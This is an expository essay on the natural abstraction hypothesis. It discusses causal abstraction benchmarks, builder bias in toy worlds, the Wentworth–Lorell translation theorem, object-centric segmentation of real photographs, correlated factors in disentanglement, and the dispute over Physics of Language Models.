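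An explanation can have a low error and still be uninteresting, as the coarse version of rule 146 showed. The error can also be a stricter test than the natural abstraction hypothesis requires. One of the six small faults concerns a state that the system never reaches by itself, so a summary could be wrong about that state and still be good for every natural one.

The processor shows how much harder it is to find an explanation than to check one. Jonas and Kording failed to explain their microprocessor even though some of their methods were causal and engineers had designed the chip in modules. In the benchmark, Méloux and colleagues supplied the right high-level variables for the 6502, the contents of its registers, and the Causal Abstraction Error could then detect a single stuck bit.

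Saulus and colleagues try to find the high-level variables automatically. They assume that low-level variables affect one another only through a small number of hidden factors. If neurons 1 and 2 both influence neurons 5 and 6, for example, all four connections might pass through one factor. They also assume that every factor has at least one low-level variable that feeds into it alone and at least one that depends on it alone, called "anchors". They prove that the pattern of connections then determines the factors uniquely, apart from their numbering, and that the factors form a causal abstraction of the system. The factors' values are determined only up to a reversible recoding, which reduces to a change of scale and offset under certain linearity conditions.

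Researchers tested the method on five small networks trained to recognise multiples of 6 below a million. People would normally check whether the number is even and whether its digits add up to a multiple of 3. Without being told this, the method reduced each network's 96 hidden units to three factors, one of which correlated with whether the number is even at 0.80 on average. Controls based on divisibility by unrelated primes, such as 5, 7 and 11, scored at most 0.14. The control scores come from a different measure, but it also detects nonlinear relationships, so the change of measure probably doesn't explain the gap.

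The controls are fairly easy to beat, though, because divisibility by 5, 7 or 11 has nothing to do with the answer. Evenness does. A factor that simply stored the network's final answer would have a correlation of 0.45 with it:

(1/6 − 1/6 × 1/2) / √(1/6 × 5/6 × 1/2 × 1/2) ≈ 0.45.

The observed 0.80 is well above that, so the factor probably represents more than the answer. The evidence for divisibility by 3 is much weaker, with a score of 0.32. Saulus and colleagues note that a low score is hard to interpret because a network may solve the problem in some other way. They also had to choose the number of factors themselves, and they have not yet tested whether changing a discovered factor changes the network's answers as expected.

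### What success would show for each claim

A successful test of abstractability would produce short summaries like those of Wentworth's linear networks, which required no learner. A low Causal Abstraction Error is related evidence, since it means that the high-level variables predict one another without the details. But Méloux and colleagues chose their ten systems because good explanations of them already existed, so the benchmark can't show how common such systems are.

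If the learner's variables are meant to be human-compatible, their form matters as well as their content, since few people would recognise the two mixtures of size and brightness. The experimenter therefore needs the learner's variable to match the human one, apart from differences that people regard as trivial, such as a change of units. If translating between the two takes a large neural network, the match is little evidence that the learner shares the human concept. This test is easier when the planted variables have everyday names, but a person still has to judge unfamiliar summaries.

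Recovery in a single learner is weak evidence of convergence, partly because the experimenter may have built in the preference that led to it. For example, slots favour separate objects, and SciNet's rule of constant change favours angles measured from the Sun. Repeating the experiment with new random weights shows whether the result was luck, a real possibility given how much the seed affected disentanglement. Testing whether the design was responsible also requires learners with different architectures and training goals.

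Experimenters should also compare the learners with one another as well as with the answer key. An experimenter who probed several Othello networks only for black and white could miss that they all represent pieces as "mine" and "theirs". As with probes, the map from one network to another has to be simple and has to work on new cases, because a powerful enough map can translate between any two networks that preserve the whole input, whatever they have learned. Experimenters can also check what the learners discard, as Cagnetta and colleagues did by swapping synonyms, because learners that share a summary should leave out the same details.

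Varying the training goal may be the hardest of these tests to pass, because changing the goal alone changed what Koch-Janusz and Ringel's networks learned about the dimer model.

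## Can worlds built by people test what is natural?

Every criterion for recovery compares a learner with an answer key, and people wrote or selected all the keys. A builder who thinks in terms of objects writes a program that draws objects, picks a network with slots for objects, and scores it on how well it separates objects. If the network succeeds, the builder may have learned only that a human concept can pass from a program through data into a network. Established models still have this problem. Physicists study the Ising model partly because its large-scale behaviour is simple enough to describe, and people watch the Game of Life because it produces patterns that interest them. Worlds whose high-level structure means nothing to people rarely become test cases, because nobody has an answer key for them.

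In 2021, a reader asked Wentworth whether creating both the environment and the "perceiver" that learns from it would "risk introducing bias." The reader wondered how anyone could tell, if the perceiver produced human-like structures, whether those structures came from the world or from Wentworth. The reader added that mathematics is also a tool that people built for their own use.

Wentworth said these were the right questions, and replied that most of his key ideas don't mention an observer. He argued that information at a distance is a property of the system, as energy conservation is. Aliens with a radically different physics might have no word for energy, but any prediction they made that violated its conservation would be wrong. A correct prediction would also stay correct in any notation.

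### Planted, derived and noticed variables

This reply applies to a system that already exists. It does not address who chose the system, so its strength depends on where the known variable came from.

For planted variables, the reply is only partly convincing. In the example of the two biased coins, the halves of the output share almost 1 bit of information, whoever wrote the program. But the builder gave the flips a single simple cause. A learner that recovers the coin's bias can evidently find such a cause when one exists, but its success is no evidence of how often one exists in the real world. The case for treating the builder's labels as natural is even weaker. A programmer who draws shapes by size and brightness could have used two mixtures of those variables and produced the same images. Still, learners don't always recover the builder's concepts, as Othello-GPT's "mine" and "theirs"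 showed.

The reply works best for derived variables. Nobody wrote magnetization into the Ising model, and the model's critical temperature would be the same if Onsager had never calculated it. But there is still a sampling problem, because physicists use the model to explain magnets. Recovering magnetization is therefore good evidence about the learner but weak evidence that most systems have such a variable.

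Gliders and other noticed variables fall in between. Conway's rule guarantees that a glider moves one cell diagonally every four steps, but people decide to treat the successive patterns as one moving thing. The filters that found rule 54's particles in the raw cells help here, because they worked without a description of what a particle looks like. But they still relied on a general notion that came from people, that an object is a break in a regular background.

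### How abstractions could depend on the observer

*Abstractions are not Natural* argues that when two minds share an abstraction, it is almost always because the minds are similar. A learner with a black-and-white camera won't form the concept "blue", however long it explores. Defenders of the hypothesis would probably accept that and add the condition that the learners have similar sensors. The post argues that the learners also need similar environments, constraints and goals.

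Its example for goals is a board of 6 × 6 pixels that start out black or white at random. A player moves a cursor around and can flip the pixel under it. Player A scores a point for every black pixel in the top half and every white one in the bottom half. Player B scores for white pixels on the outer rim and black ones in the 4 × 4 centre. These are the boards they aim for, with # for black:

```
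Player A    Player B
######      ......
######      .####.
######      .####.
......      .####.
......      .####.
......      ......
```

With plenty of memory, either player could store a separate instruction for each of the 36 pixels. With little memory, A needs the concepts "top half" and "bottom half", while B needs "rim" and "centre". The players therefore divide the same world differently, even though they see it through the same sensors. According to the post, if the hypothesis covers only learners that are alike in all these respects, it comes close to the trivial claim that identical learners learn identical things.

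The example counts less against the claim about information at a distance. If the starting pixels are independent, no pixel helps to predict another, so there is nothing for a natural latent to summarise. The halves and the rim exist only in the scoring rules until someone plays. Suppose an observer finds a finished board and doesn't know who played. The observer can tell from any 3 × 3 quarter whether it was A or B, and can then work out the rest of the board. The player's identity is therefore a natural latent over the four quarters, and anyone who wants to predict finished boards will need it.

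In the comments, Wentworth agreed that learners need mostly the same environment to converge, but not the same senses or goals. People can't see infrared light or radio waves, yet they found concepts for both useful. He called a lack of convergence between learners with different goals "one of the most canonical things which would falsify" the hypothesis, provided that the goals reward fairly general abilities and the learners achieve those goals. A narrow learner may use only some of the natural abstractions.

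That is a reasonable condition, but it makes toy worlds less useful as tests. Nearly all the learners in them have one narrow goal, so a defender can blame any disagreement between them on that narrowness. Wentworth makes a more testable prediction, that the natural abstractions in an environment form a discrete set. If so, narrow learners should use different parts of that set, with no continuum of abstractions in between.

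Wentworth also argues that observers with unusual interests still have to rely on the usual variables. For example, an observer might care only about where one gas molecule will be. Because of chaos, they can't predict its position far ahead any better than pressure, volume and temperature allow, unless their instruments are extraordinarily precise. Wentworth accepts, though, that observers with different senses may start from different summaries.

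### Who chooses the coarse-graining?

Critics have also questioned Wentworth's favourite example, the gas. To define its entropy, physicists count the microstates compatible with a macrostate. Positions and velocities are continuous, so they first have to divide the possible states into small cells, and the classical laws of motion don't determine the size of a cell. If they use the exact probabilities, the entropy never changes. It increases only in a coarse description that somebody has chosen.

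The size of the cells matters less than this suggests. Halving every cell doubles the count for every macrostate, which adds the same constant, *k* ln 2, to every entropy, so the differences between entropies stay the same. The choice of macrovariables matters more, because a different choice groups different microstates together.

Shalizi and Moore, in *What Is a Macrostate*, attribute part of the answer to the observer and part to the system. They consider a purely subjective account absurd, because an ice cube would then melt when somebody became ignorant enough about it. A purely objective account would allow only one level of description, but physicists successfully describe the same fluid by its overall totals and by its local densities. Shalizi and Moore propose that the observer starts with whatever he or she can measure. If these variables don't predict their own future as well as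 possible, the observer adds more until they do. Someone who sees only a pendulum's angle, for example, has to add its velocity. They show that for any starting set there is a unique coarsest description at which this process can stop, made up of the causal states.

If every learner in a simulated world receives the same cells or pixels, they all share the subjective starting point, and the rules of the world determine the best summary. But a builder who supplies different low-level data may get different correct answers.

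### Green, grue and the choice of coordinates

The philosopher Nelson Goodman posed a puzzle that affects even learners with identical data. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* explains it with emeralds. Something is *grue* if it is green and examined before a certain future time *t*, or blue and not examined before *t*. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. The evidence therefore seems to support "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally, but they predict different colors for any emerald first examined after *t*.

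The mention of a time in the definition of "grue" isn't a good reason to reject it, because a speaker who grew up with "grue" and its counterpart "bleen" would also mention a time when defining green, as "grue if examined before *t*, otherwise bleen". Goodman concluded that people prefer "green" because they have used it in many more past predictions, which he called entrenchment. If he was right, which concepts seem natural depends partly on the history of a language.

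Simulated worlds offer another way to choose between concepts that can each be defined from the other. In Othello, if you know whose turn it is, you can define "black" from "mine" or "mine" from "black", but the rules are simpler when stated with "mine".

A reader of *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* pointed out a related problem. Whether things form a cluster depends on the coordinates used to describe them. Colours that are close together in red, green and blue components may not be close in hue, saturation and lightness. Another reader replied that research on natural abstractions avoids this problem by using information. In their example, dots are drawn from two bell curves and then put through a smooth, reversible distortion. The clusters disappear, but you can still infer that there were two sources and guess which one each dot came from.

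Mutual information stays the same if you relabel each part of a system separately. But redundancy also depends on how the system is divided into parts, so this reply replaces the choice of coordinates with a choice of parts.

### Patterns that pay for themselves

In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) argued that a pattern in data is real if there is a more efficient description of the data than the bit-by-bit one, whether or not anyone can think of it. By this standard, a pattern isn't real just because someone planted it. As an example, he printed frames of 900 dots, in which ten black dots alternate with ten white ones to form bars, and added different amounts of noise. Sending a frame dot by dot takes 900 bits, so the pattern in it counts as real if the frame can be described in fewer.

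If noise flips 1% of the dots, an efficient list of the exceptions takes about 73 bits, plus a few to describe the bars. With a quarter of the dots flipped, the list takes about 730 bits, still fewer than the 900 needed to record every dot. With half flipped, the list takes all 900, so describing the bars saves nothing. Dennett's noisiest frame came from the same program as the others but looks like pure noise. Although he had put a pattern in it, he resisted saying that it contains a hidden one.

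Gliders easily pass this test. An undisturbed glider moves 100 cells along the diagonal in 400 steps, which takes one division to work out. Applying Conway's rule to just the 5 × 5 patch around the glider at each step takes 10,000 cell updates. This saving in computation doesn't depend on anyone's taste, though the shortcut is slightly risky because stray debris can break a glider.

Dennett called his realism mild. He imagined two people who bet on the next dot in a noisy frame of bars. Jones uses the plain bars and accepts many errors. Brown also uses a pattern he has found in some of the noise, so he makes fewer errors but has to calculate much more. Both get rich, so Dennett counted both patterns as real. Which one is better to use depends on how much errors and effort matter. Dennett also thought that creatures with other senses or interests might see patterns that people miss. His argument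 therefore supports the view that abstractions are objective, but it doesn't imply that all learners will choose the same ones.

*Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* attributes agreement between learners to shared pressures, as in convergent evolution. Sharks and dolphins have similar shapes because both need to move fast through water. But both also have a spine, and squid, which don't, evolved a very different body. Similarly, all learners have to spend resources on computation, which pushes them towards compact descriptions, but their design affects which ones they find.

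The post returns to the image classifiers that confuse apples with toasters. When researchers required a classifier to give consistent answers at several resolutions, it became much harder to fool, and the changes that still fooled it made sense to people. One attack turned a cloud into a mountain by adding a dark outline and using the white pixels as snow. Without this requirement, training on the same photographs had produced less human-like concepts.

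If that is typical, agreement between similar learners can't show that an abstraction is natural. An experimenter has to change the pressures on the learners and see whether they still form the abstraction. One commenter objected that the important pressures, to predict well and to save time and memory, are close to universal. If so, there may be little practical difference between a natural abstraction and a convergent one.

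### Letting a theorem choose the variable

A builder can also let a theorem decide which variable the learner should find. Wentworth and Lorell prove one about two agents, Alice and Bob, who have different models of the same world. Both models cover two observable parts of the world, X₁ and X₂, and each explains them with its own hidden variable, Λ_A for Alice and Λ_B for Bob. The theorem assumes that:

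- Alice and Bob make the same predictions about X₁ and X₂.
- They agree on how to divide their observations into these two parts.
- Both hidden variables satisfy mediation, so X₁ and X₂ are independent given Λ_A, and also given Λ_B.

Under these assumptions, Alice can guarantee that Λ_A is a function of Λ_B, whatever variable Bob uses, if and only if Λ_A also satisfies redundancy, which makes it a natural latent.

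To see why redundancy is enough, note that it lets Alice compute her variable from either part:

Λ_A = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂).

Given the value of Λ_B, X₁ and X₂ are independent, so f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are too. But these two are always equal, and a quantity can be independent of itself only if it doesn't vary. Λ_A can therefore take only one value for each value of Λ_B.

Redundancy is also necessary, because Bob could use X₁ as his hidden variable. Mediation would then hold trivially, since once he knows X₁, he can't learn any more about it from X₂. He could also use X₂. For Λ_A to be a function of Bob's variable in both cases, it must be a function of X₁ alone and of X₂ alone, which is redundancy. If Bob's variable is also a natural latent, translation works in both directions.

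The result also holds approximately. Suppose someone flips a coin 1,000 times, notes which side came up more often, then flips it 1,000 more times. The coin's bias is equally likely to take any value. Knowing the second batch of flips leaves an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about which side came up more often in the first. The theorem then guarantees that knowing the coin's bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about that side.

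This answers much of the objection, because the conditions don't refer to human concepts. Once the builder has fixed the rules and the parts, anyone can calculate whether a variable meets the conditions. But the theorem is weaker than the convergence claim, because Bob's variable might be the complete microstate, and the function that extracts Alice's variable from it might be too complicated to use. Wentworth and Lorell's intuition, which they don't prove, is that learners with limited capacity will represent natural latents, since a natural latent contains the least information of any variable that satisfies mediation. They also note that a natural latent doesn't always exist.

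The theorem doesn't solve Goodman's puzzle either. It is about translation between agents who already agree on what they will observe. Someone who expects blue emeralds after *t* makes different predictions from someone who expects green ones, which violates the first assumption.

### Why parity fails

The theorem can also rule out a variable that the builder planted. Suppose a program draws a random hidden bit, flips *n* − 1 fair coins, and sets one last coin so that the number of heads is odd if the hidden bit is 1 and even if it is 0. The hidden bit then equals the parity of the number of heads, and the builder planted it as deliberately as the bias in the earlier example.

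Yet any *n* − 1 of the coins give no information about the parity, because the missing coin is equally likely to make the total odd or even. Parity therefore fails even the weak form of redundancy. It also fails mediation, because the coins are independent only when the parity is unknown. Someone who knows the parity can work out any coin from the others, so the mutual information between one coin and the rest rises from 0 bits to 1.

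The direction of magnetization in a cold Ising grid, by contrast, very nearly meets both conditions over large, distant patches.

But the result for parity depends on the choice of parts. Suppose a program resets 100 coins at random at every step, keeping only their parity fixed. Let X₁ be all the coins now and X₂ all the coins one step later. The parity can be computed from either, and given the parity they are independent, so parity is an exact natural latent for these parts. An observer who misreads each coin 1% of the time would get the parity right only 57% of the time, whereas one misread coin changes the share of heads by one percentage point. Parity is therefore of little use to observers with imperfect senses, but an observer who sees every coin perfectly should track it.

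Parity would fare better under other theories because it is not redundant across the coins. *Reconciling emergences* (2020) links a system's capacity for emergent features to *synergy*, which is information that the parts carry together but not separately. The parity of the 100 coins is an extreme case, since all 100 together help to predict the future while any 99 don't help at all. A builder who relies on a theorem must still choose which one, although other people can examine and dispute that choice.

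### Experiments that would answer the objection

Drawing the rules at random would reduce the builder's influence. Wentworth's linear networks had random weights, and the Random Hierarchy Model has random rules, but people still chose the first's planar graph and the second's hierarchy. In a stricter experiment, the builder would draw rules from a broad class, calculate which variables are natural latents in each world, and only then train the learners. Worlds without a natural latent should stay in the sample as controls, to measure how often the method falsely detects an abstraction.

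The builder would still have to choose the class of rules. Exact coarse-grainings are common among elementary cellular automata but extremely rare among arbitrary rules for cells with four values, so this choice could largely determine the result. One defence is to impose only general features that physics also has, such as local interactions.

Another design makes a planted variable compete with a natural one. A program could pick one of two biased coins, flip it 200 times, and change the last flip if necessary to plant a parity. A learner that can store only one bit and has to predict the second half of the flips from the first should store which coin it is. This result would be unsurprising because the parity is useless for that task, so testing the hypothesis would require repeating the experiment with many different tasks. If the hypothesis is right, learners should keep storing the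 coin's identity but store the parity only when the task requires it.

Parity isn't an ideal competitor, though, because neural networks often have trouble learning it even when they need it. A fairer competitor would be as conspicuous and easy to learn as the natural variable. The strongly coupled spin pairs that Koch-Janusz and Ringel added to the dimer model would be a good choice.

Experimenters could test Wentworth's claim about a discrete set by training many narrow learners with different goals in one world. If he is right, the learners should mostly arrive at the same few variables. The pixel game would be a useful control because its random starting boards have no natural division, so each new scoring rule should lead learners to divide the board differently.

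The people who judge the results shouldn't know the answer in advance, since someone who expects to find energy may keep trying functions of the learned variables until one resembles it. One team could build the worlds and seal the answer key, along with the criterion for a match. A second team would train the learners and describe the variables the learners find before anyone opens the key. For noticed variables, experimenters could show automata to people who have never seen one and ask them to mark anything that deserves a name. They should first check that these people mark the same objects, because otherwise there is no single human answer for a learner to match.

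## Do results from toy worlds carry over to realistic data?

A sealed answer key would keep the builder's expectations out of the scoring, but the simulated world would still be much simpler than the real one. Ordinary photographs and web pages have no answer key, so some researchers use photographs in which people have outlined the objects, and one group built a robot to photograph every combination of known factors.

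### Objects in photographs

Slot Attention separated the objects in CLEVR's rendered scenes almost perfectly. Yang and Yang, in *Promising or Elusive?* (2022), tested whether Slot Attention, MONet, IODINE and an earlier method called AIR could do the same with photographs. They trained more than 130 models from scratch on three sets of synthetic images and three sets of photographs of household objects (YCB), indoor scenes (ScanNet) and everyday life (COCO). They made the photographs easier by blanking out the background and limiting each image to about two to six objects. The methods did well on the synthetic images, especially IODINE and Slot Attention, but all four failed badly on every set of photographs.

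To find out why, Yang and Yang measured how much the colour varies within each object, how far its outline is from convex, how similar the objects in an image are in colour, and how much they differ in size. They then edited the photographs to remove these complications separately and together. Painting each object in its average colour helped almost every method considerably, as did giving the objects clearly different textures. Filling in the outlines and evening out the sizes usually helped less. With all four edits, the methods did as well as on synthetic images.

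By that point the photographs had become flat, convex patches of similar size in distinct colours, so the final result is less informative than the partial edits. MONet relied mainly on colour and gained little from changes to shape or size, whereas AIR hardly improved unless the objects were of similar size. In a toy scene, colour, shape and size all distinguish the same objects, so methods that rely on different cues can still agree, which makes their agreement weaker evidence of convergence than it appears. *Benchmarking and Analysis of Unsupervised Object Segmentation from Real-world Single Images* (2023), a longer version of the study, used seven properties, including some of the background, and again found that the methods failed on real images.

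### Reconstructing features instead of pixels

All these methods learn by reproducing pixels, and much of the variation in a photograph's pixels comes from texture and lighting. Principal component analysis had a similar problem with some of the spin models, where the features that varied most weren't the important ones.

*Bridging the Gap to Real-World Object-Centric Learning* (2022) introduced DINOSAUR, which trains Slot Attention to reproduce features of the image instead of its pixels. The features for each patch of the image come from a network already trained on ImageNet photographs, without labels, by a method called DINO. These features tend to be similar across an object even where its colours differ, so a single slot can describe the whole object.

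DINOSAUR found many of the objects in COCO photographs, and the improvement came from using pretrained features as the target. When the researchers gave Slot Attention these features as input but still trained it to reproduce pixels, it divided the images into stripes. When they trained the input network from scratch and kept the features as the target, the system worked about as well as with a pretrained input network. Still, DINOSAUR's adjusted Rand index on COCO was only about 41 out of 100.

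Whether this still tests the natural abstraction hypothesis depends on what the pretrained features contribute. They require no labels, and features from four different pretraining methods gave similar results. Three methods scored between 40.4 and 40.9, and the fourth, which learns by filling in hidden patches of an image, scored 37.7. This is modest evidence from real photographs that different training goals lead to features that distinguish the same objects.

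But all four methods learned from ImageNet, a collection of photographs that people selected, most of which show one main object. Yang and Yang therefore considered systems with such features "no longer purely unsupervised". The features also account for much of the performance, since clustering them with k-means alone gave better masks than the original Slot Attention. *Self-supervised Object-Centric Learning for Videos* (2023) likewise notes that a traditional graph-partitioning method can locate objects in DINO features without further training. DINOSAUR's success is therefore mainly evidence about pretraining. A cleaner test would repeat the pretraining on footage that nobody had framed around objects.

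Learners can also use motion to find objects. In *Unsupervised Segmentation in Real-World Images via Spelke Object Inference*, Chen, Venkatesh and colleagues (2022) defined an object as physical stuff that moves together. Their network learned from motion how to group the parts of a still image, and it outperformed earlier self-supervised methods on real images from robotics. The assumption that an object's parts move together is still built in, but it is a fact about the physical world that any learner with a video camera could use.

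By 2025, models trained on images with outlined objects were well ahead of slot-based methods at separating objects. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues, 2025) compared the two approaches on rendered scenes of 11 to 23 scanned objects. Scores were the average overlap between each true object and its best-matching predicted mask. The best slot-based method scored 29.9%, and a segmentation model trained on 151,000 other images scored 63.8%. Rubinstein and colleagues concluded that powerful segmentation models can largely solve the problem of separating objects. That may be true for engineers, but results from a model trained on people's outlines can't show that learners would find the same objects without being shown outlines.

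### Cars, or this car and that car?

The correct way to divide a photograph into objects is also less clear than it is for a toy scene. In DINOSAUR, one design of the network that turns slots back into features tended to give each object its own slot, while another tended to put related objects, such as several animals of the same kind, into one slot. The number of slots also affected whether an object stayed whole or was split into parts.

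In *HSA*, Madan, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used labels for 10% of the training images to train one system to divide photographs at three levels: foreground and background, categories, and individual objects. The table gives the adjusted Rand index on COCO. Each column uses the best existing method at each level, and those methods needed a separate model for each level.

| Level | Best without labels | Best with 10% labels | Madan and colleagues |
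|---|---|---|---|
| Foreground and background | 29.9 | 52.2 | 69.0 |
| Categories | 40.6 | 43.1 | 55.2 |
| Individual objects | 36.7 | 37.1 | 47.1 |

Madan and colleagues argue that such a hierarchy can't emerge without supervision because category names are human constructs. If they are right, human-compatibility fails for categories, at least for learners that see only images. But their experiment doesn't show that labels are necessary, only that they help, and a learner could form the groups without knowing their names. DINOSAUR had already begun to group objects by category without labels.

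### The same robot, simulated and real

*On the Transfer of Inductive Bias from Simulation to the Real World* (2019) describes a robot arm that holds a printed object inside a closed box. The researchers took 1,036,800 photographs, one for every combination of 6 object colours, 6 shapes, 2 sizes, 3 camera heights, 3 background colours and 40 positions for each of the arm's two joints. They also rendered every combination in two styles, one almost indistinguishable from the photographs and one simplified. They trained 270 variational autoencoders, using the same six methods as the study of 12,600 models.

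Networks trained on either set of rendered images separated the factors poorly when tested on photographs. But the choice of method and settings carried over quite well. The best choice for the realistic renderings beat a random choice on the photographs 72% of the time, compared with 78% for the best choice for the simplified renderings. With only three random seeds per setting, this small difference could be due to chance.

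The poor transfer doesn't count heavily against the hypothesis, because these networks' training data contained no photographs to show how the factors affect real pixels. Convergence would mean that a network trained on the photographs learned the same variables as one trained on the simulation. Networks trained and tested on photographs separated the factors better than the transferred ones. Even equal scores wouldn't prove that the two groups had learned the same variables, since two networks can mix the factors to the same degree in different ways.

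### Factors that vary together

The robot's factors were independent because the researchers recorded every combination. Factors in real data are seldom independent. *On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data* (Träuble, Creager and colleagues, 2020) gives foot length and height as an example of correlated factors.

Suppose foot length and height both follow bell curves, measured in standard deviations from the average, with a correlation of 0.8. Their sum (overall size) and their difference (foot length relative to height) are then independent, and the sum accounts for 90% of the total variance. A learner that prefers independent variables will therefore do well to store these two. If it stored foot length and height as independent variables instead, it would predict that about one person in 40 is more than one standard deviation above average in foot length and more than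 one below average in height, when fewer than one in 1,000 people in the data are.

Träuble and colleagues proved a general version of this. If the true factors are correlated and the model's latent variables are independent, the model can fit the data perfectly only by mixing the factors. Mixtures therefore fit the data better than the human factors do, whereas the two fit equally well when the true factors are independent.

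Träuble and colleagues trained 4,260 models in total. In one experiment, they linked an object's size to the viewing angle in 3D Shapes and scored how hard it was to separate pairs of factors in the latent variables, with higher scores meaning more mixing.

| Correlation | Size and viewing angle | Typical other pair |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Weak | 0.13 | 0.09 |
| Medium | 0.26 | 0.09 |
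| Strong | 0.38 | 0.09 |

The effect was smaller in the other image sets. For dSprites, even the strongest correlation gave 0.17 for the linked pair, compared with 0.13 for a typical other pair.

The networks retained the separate factors. One network, examined closely, could reconstruct combinations of size and angle that never occurred in training. A simple linear correction using 100 labelled images reduced the score from 0.38 to 0.17. Training on pairs of images that differed in a single factor often separated the factors perfectly, even when the correlation was strong.

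The mixture may not be a mistake. If foot size and height nearly always go together, either one gives a good estimate of overall size, which is also a concept people use. Träuble and colleagues argue that a good model should still be able to represent one factor changing without the other, and should work for a population with different proportions. *Disentanglement and Generalization Under Correlation Shifts* (2021) shows that forcing the variables to be independent doesn't achieve this when the factors are correlated, even if every factor has a label, and recommends a form of conditional independence instead.

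### Word problems in arithmetic modulo 23

The dispute over language concerns a later part of *Physics of Language Models*, the project that also produced the grammar experiments. In 2024 Allen-Zhu and Li, with Tian Ye and Zicheng Xu, trained a version of GPT-2 from scratch on artificial word problems. A typical sentence is "The number of each Dance Studio's School Daypack equals 17." All the arithmetic is modulo 23, so 17 + 13 = 7. The network solved 99% of new problems and handled problems longer than any it had seen in training. Probes suggested that it worked out which quantities depended on which before it saw the question.

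The researchers favor artificial data because nobody knows exactly what text commercial models train on. Such a model might solve a familiar test because it has seen nearly the same problem before. In their artificial data, the researchers assigned each solution pattern to either training or testing, which guaranteed that the two sets had no pattern in common. They also said they did not want to overstate how directly the findings apply to models like GPT-4.

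*An Ill-Designed Study of Math Word Problems in Large Language Models* (Davis, 2024) argues that the experiment can't tell us anything about real word problems. The experiment's sentences are nonsense, and nearly all follow one template. In its arithmetic, seven children with 20 cookies each have two cookies in total. The researchers had called their data highly diverse because the harder problems allow at least 90 trillion solution patterns, but with 21 operations per problem, that is fewer than five choices per operation. Real problems also require common sense, such as knowing that a farmer who sells milk has less milk afterwards. Davis adds that a transformer trained only on such sentences isn't a language model, because the training text determines a model's abilities at least as much as its design does.

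Davis anticipated the reply that idealised experiments are supposed to be unrealistic. He answered that the researchers should then have used plain equations and described the work as a study of arithmetic modulo 23. He accepted that the grammar experiments study an abstract problem as such, and that if a transformer can do something in this setting, a large language model might be able to do it too. His criticism is therefore mainly about what people take the results to represent, and it applies equally to anyone who presents Othello-GPT's board as proof that chatbots model the world.

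Later work gave better evidence for the defence. In Part 4.1 of the project (2025), Allen-Zhu used artificial tasks to compare network designs, because noise often dominates the results of small training runs on real text. Models with fewer than 100 million parameters did better with "Canon layers", which mix the activity at each position with that at the three positions before it. Part 4.2 (2026) tested whether Canon layers also helped on real text, using models of up to 8 billion parameters. In all four settings for standard transformers, the worst run with Canon layers had a higher average score across 13 benchmarks than the best run without them. As with the robot images, the methods that worked better in a toy world also worked better on real data, but neither study shows that the learned variables themselves carry over.

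### How each simplification biases the result

Independent factors make toy results look too favourable to human-compatibility, because many learners prefer independent variables and the builder's factors happen to fit that preference. They also make data look harder to summarise than it may be in reality. In the foot-length example, one number captures 90% of the variance in the two measurements, but would capture only 50% if they were unrelated. Real data may therefore allow shorter summaries than a toy world with the same number of factors, even if people would divide those summaries differently.

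Tests in a world with a single level of description exaggerate how much learners converge, since the learners have no other level to choose. Photographs probably have several levels, as the diffusion experiments on images and text suggest. Scoring a learner against only one of them can understate convergence. Suppose an image consists of two cars and a tree, each covering three pixels, and a learner puts both cars in one group and the tree in another. Its adjusted Rand index is 0.5 against the individual objects but 1 against the categories.

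Toy worlds also leave out rare variables, which makes recovery look easier than it is. Each shape in dSprites appears in a third of the images. Suppose instead that a collection shows 100,000 objects of 1,000 kinds, with each kind's frequency inversely proportional to its rank. The most common kind appears about 13,400 times and the rarest about 13 times. Ignoring the rarest kind barely raises a learner's training loss, so learners could agree on the common kinds and still differ on many others. Models can lack skills for a similar reason. In Part 4.2, no model reliably beat guessing on a simple question that required combining two facts from a few short sentences, even after training on a trillion tokens. Allen-Zhu recommends adding such examples early in training, which suggests that ordinary text contains too few of them.

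The builder's choice of noise and scale can bias a result either way. Plain colours and blank backgrounds made objects too easy to find, while Wentworth deliberately set the weights of his linear networks at the critical point, where he expected short summaries to be hardest to obtain. Removing all noise can also hide an abstraction that learners with less precise measurements would need. Researchers who apply local causal states to climate data face a similar choice of scale. Builders can measure this bias by varying the setting, as Träuble and colleagues did with correlation, and reporting where recovery begins to fail.
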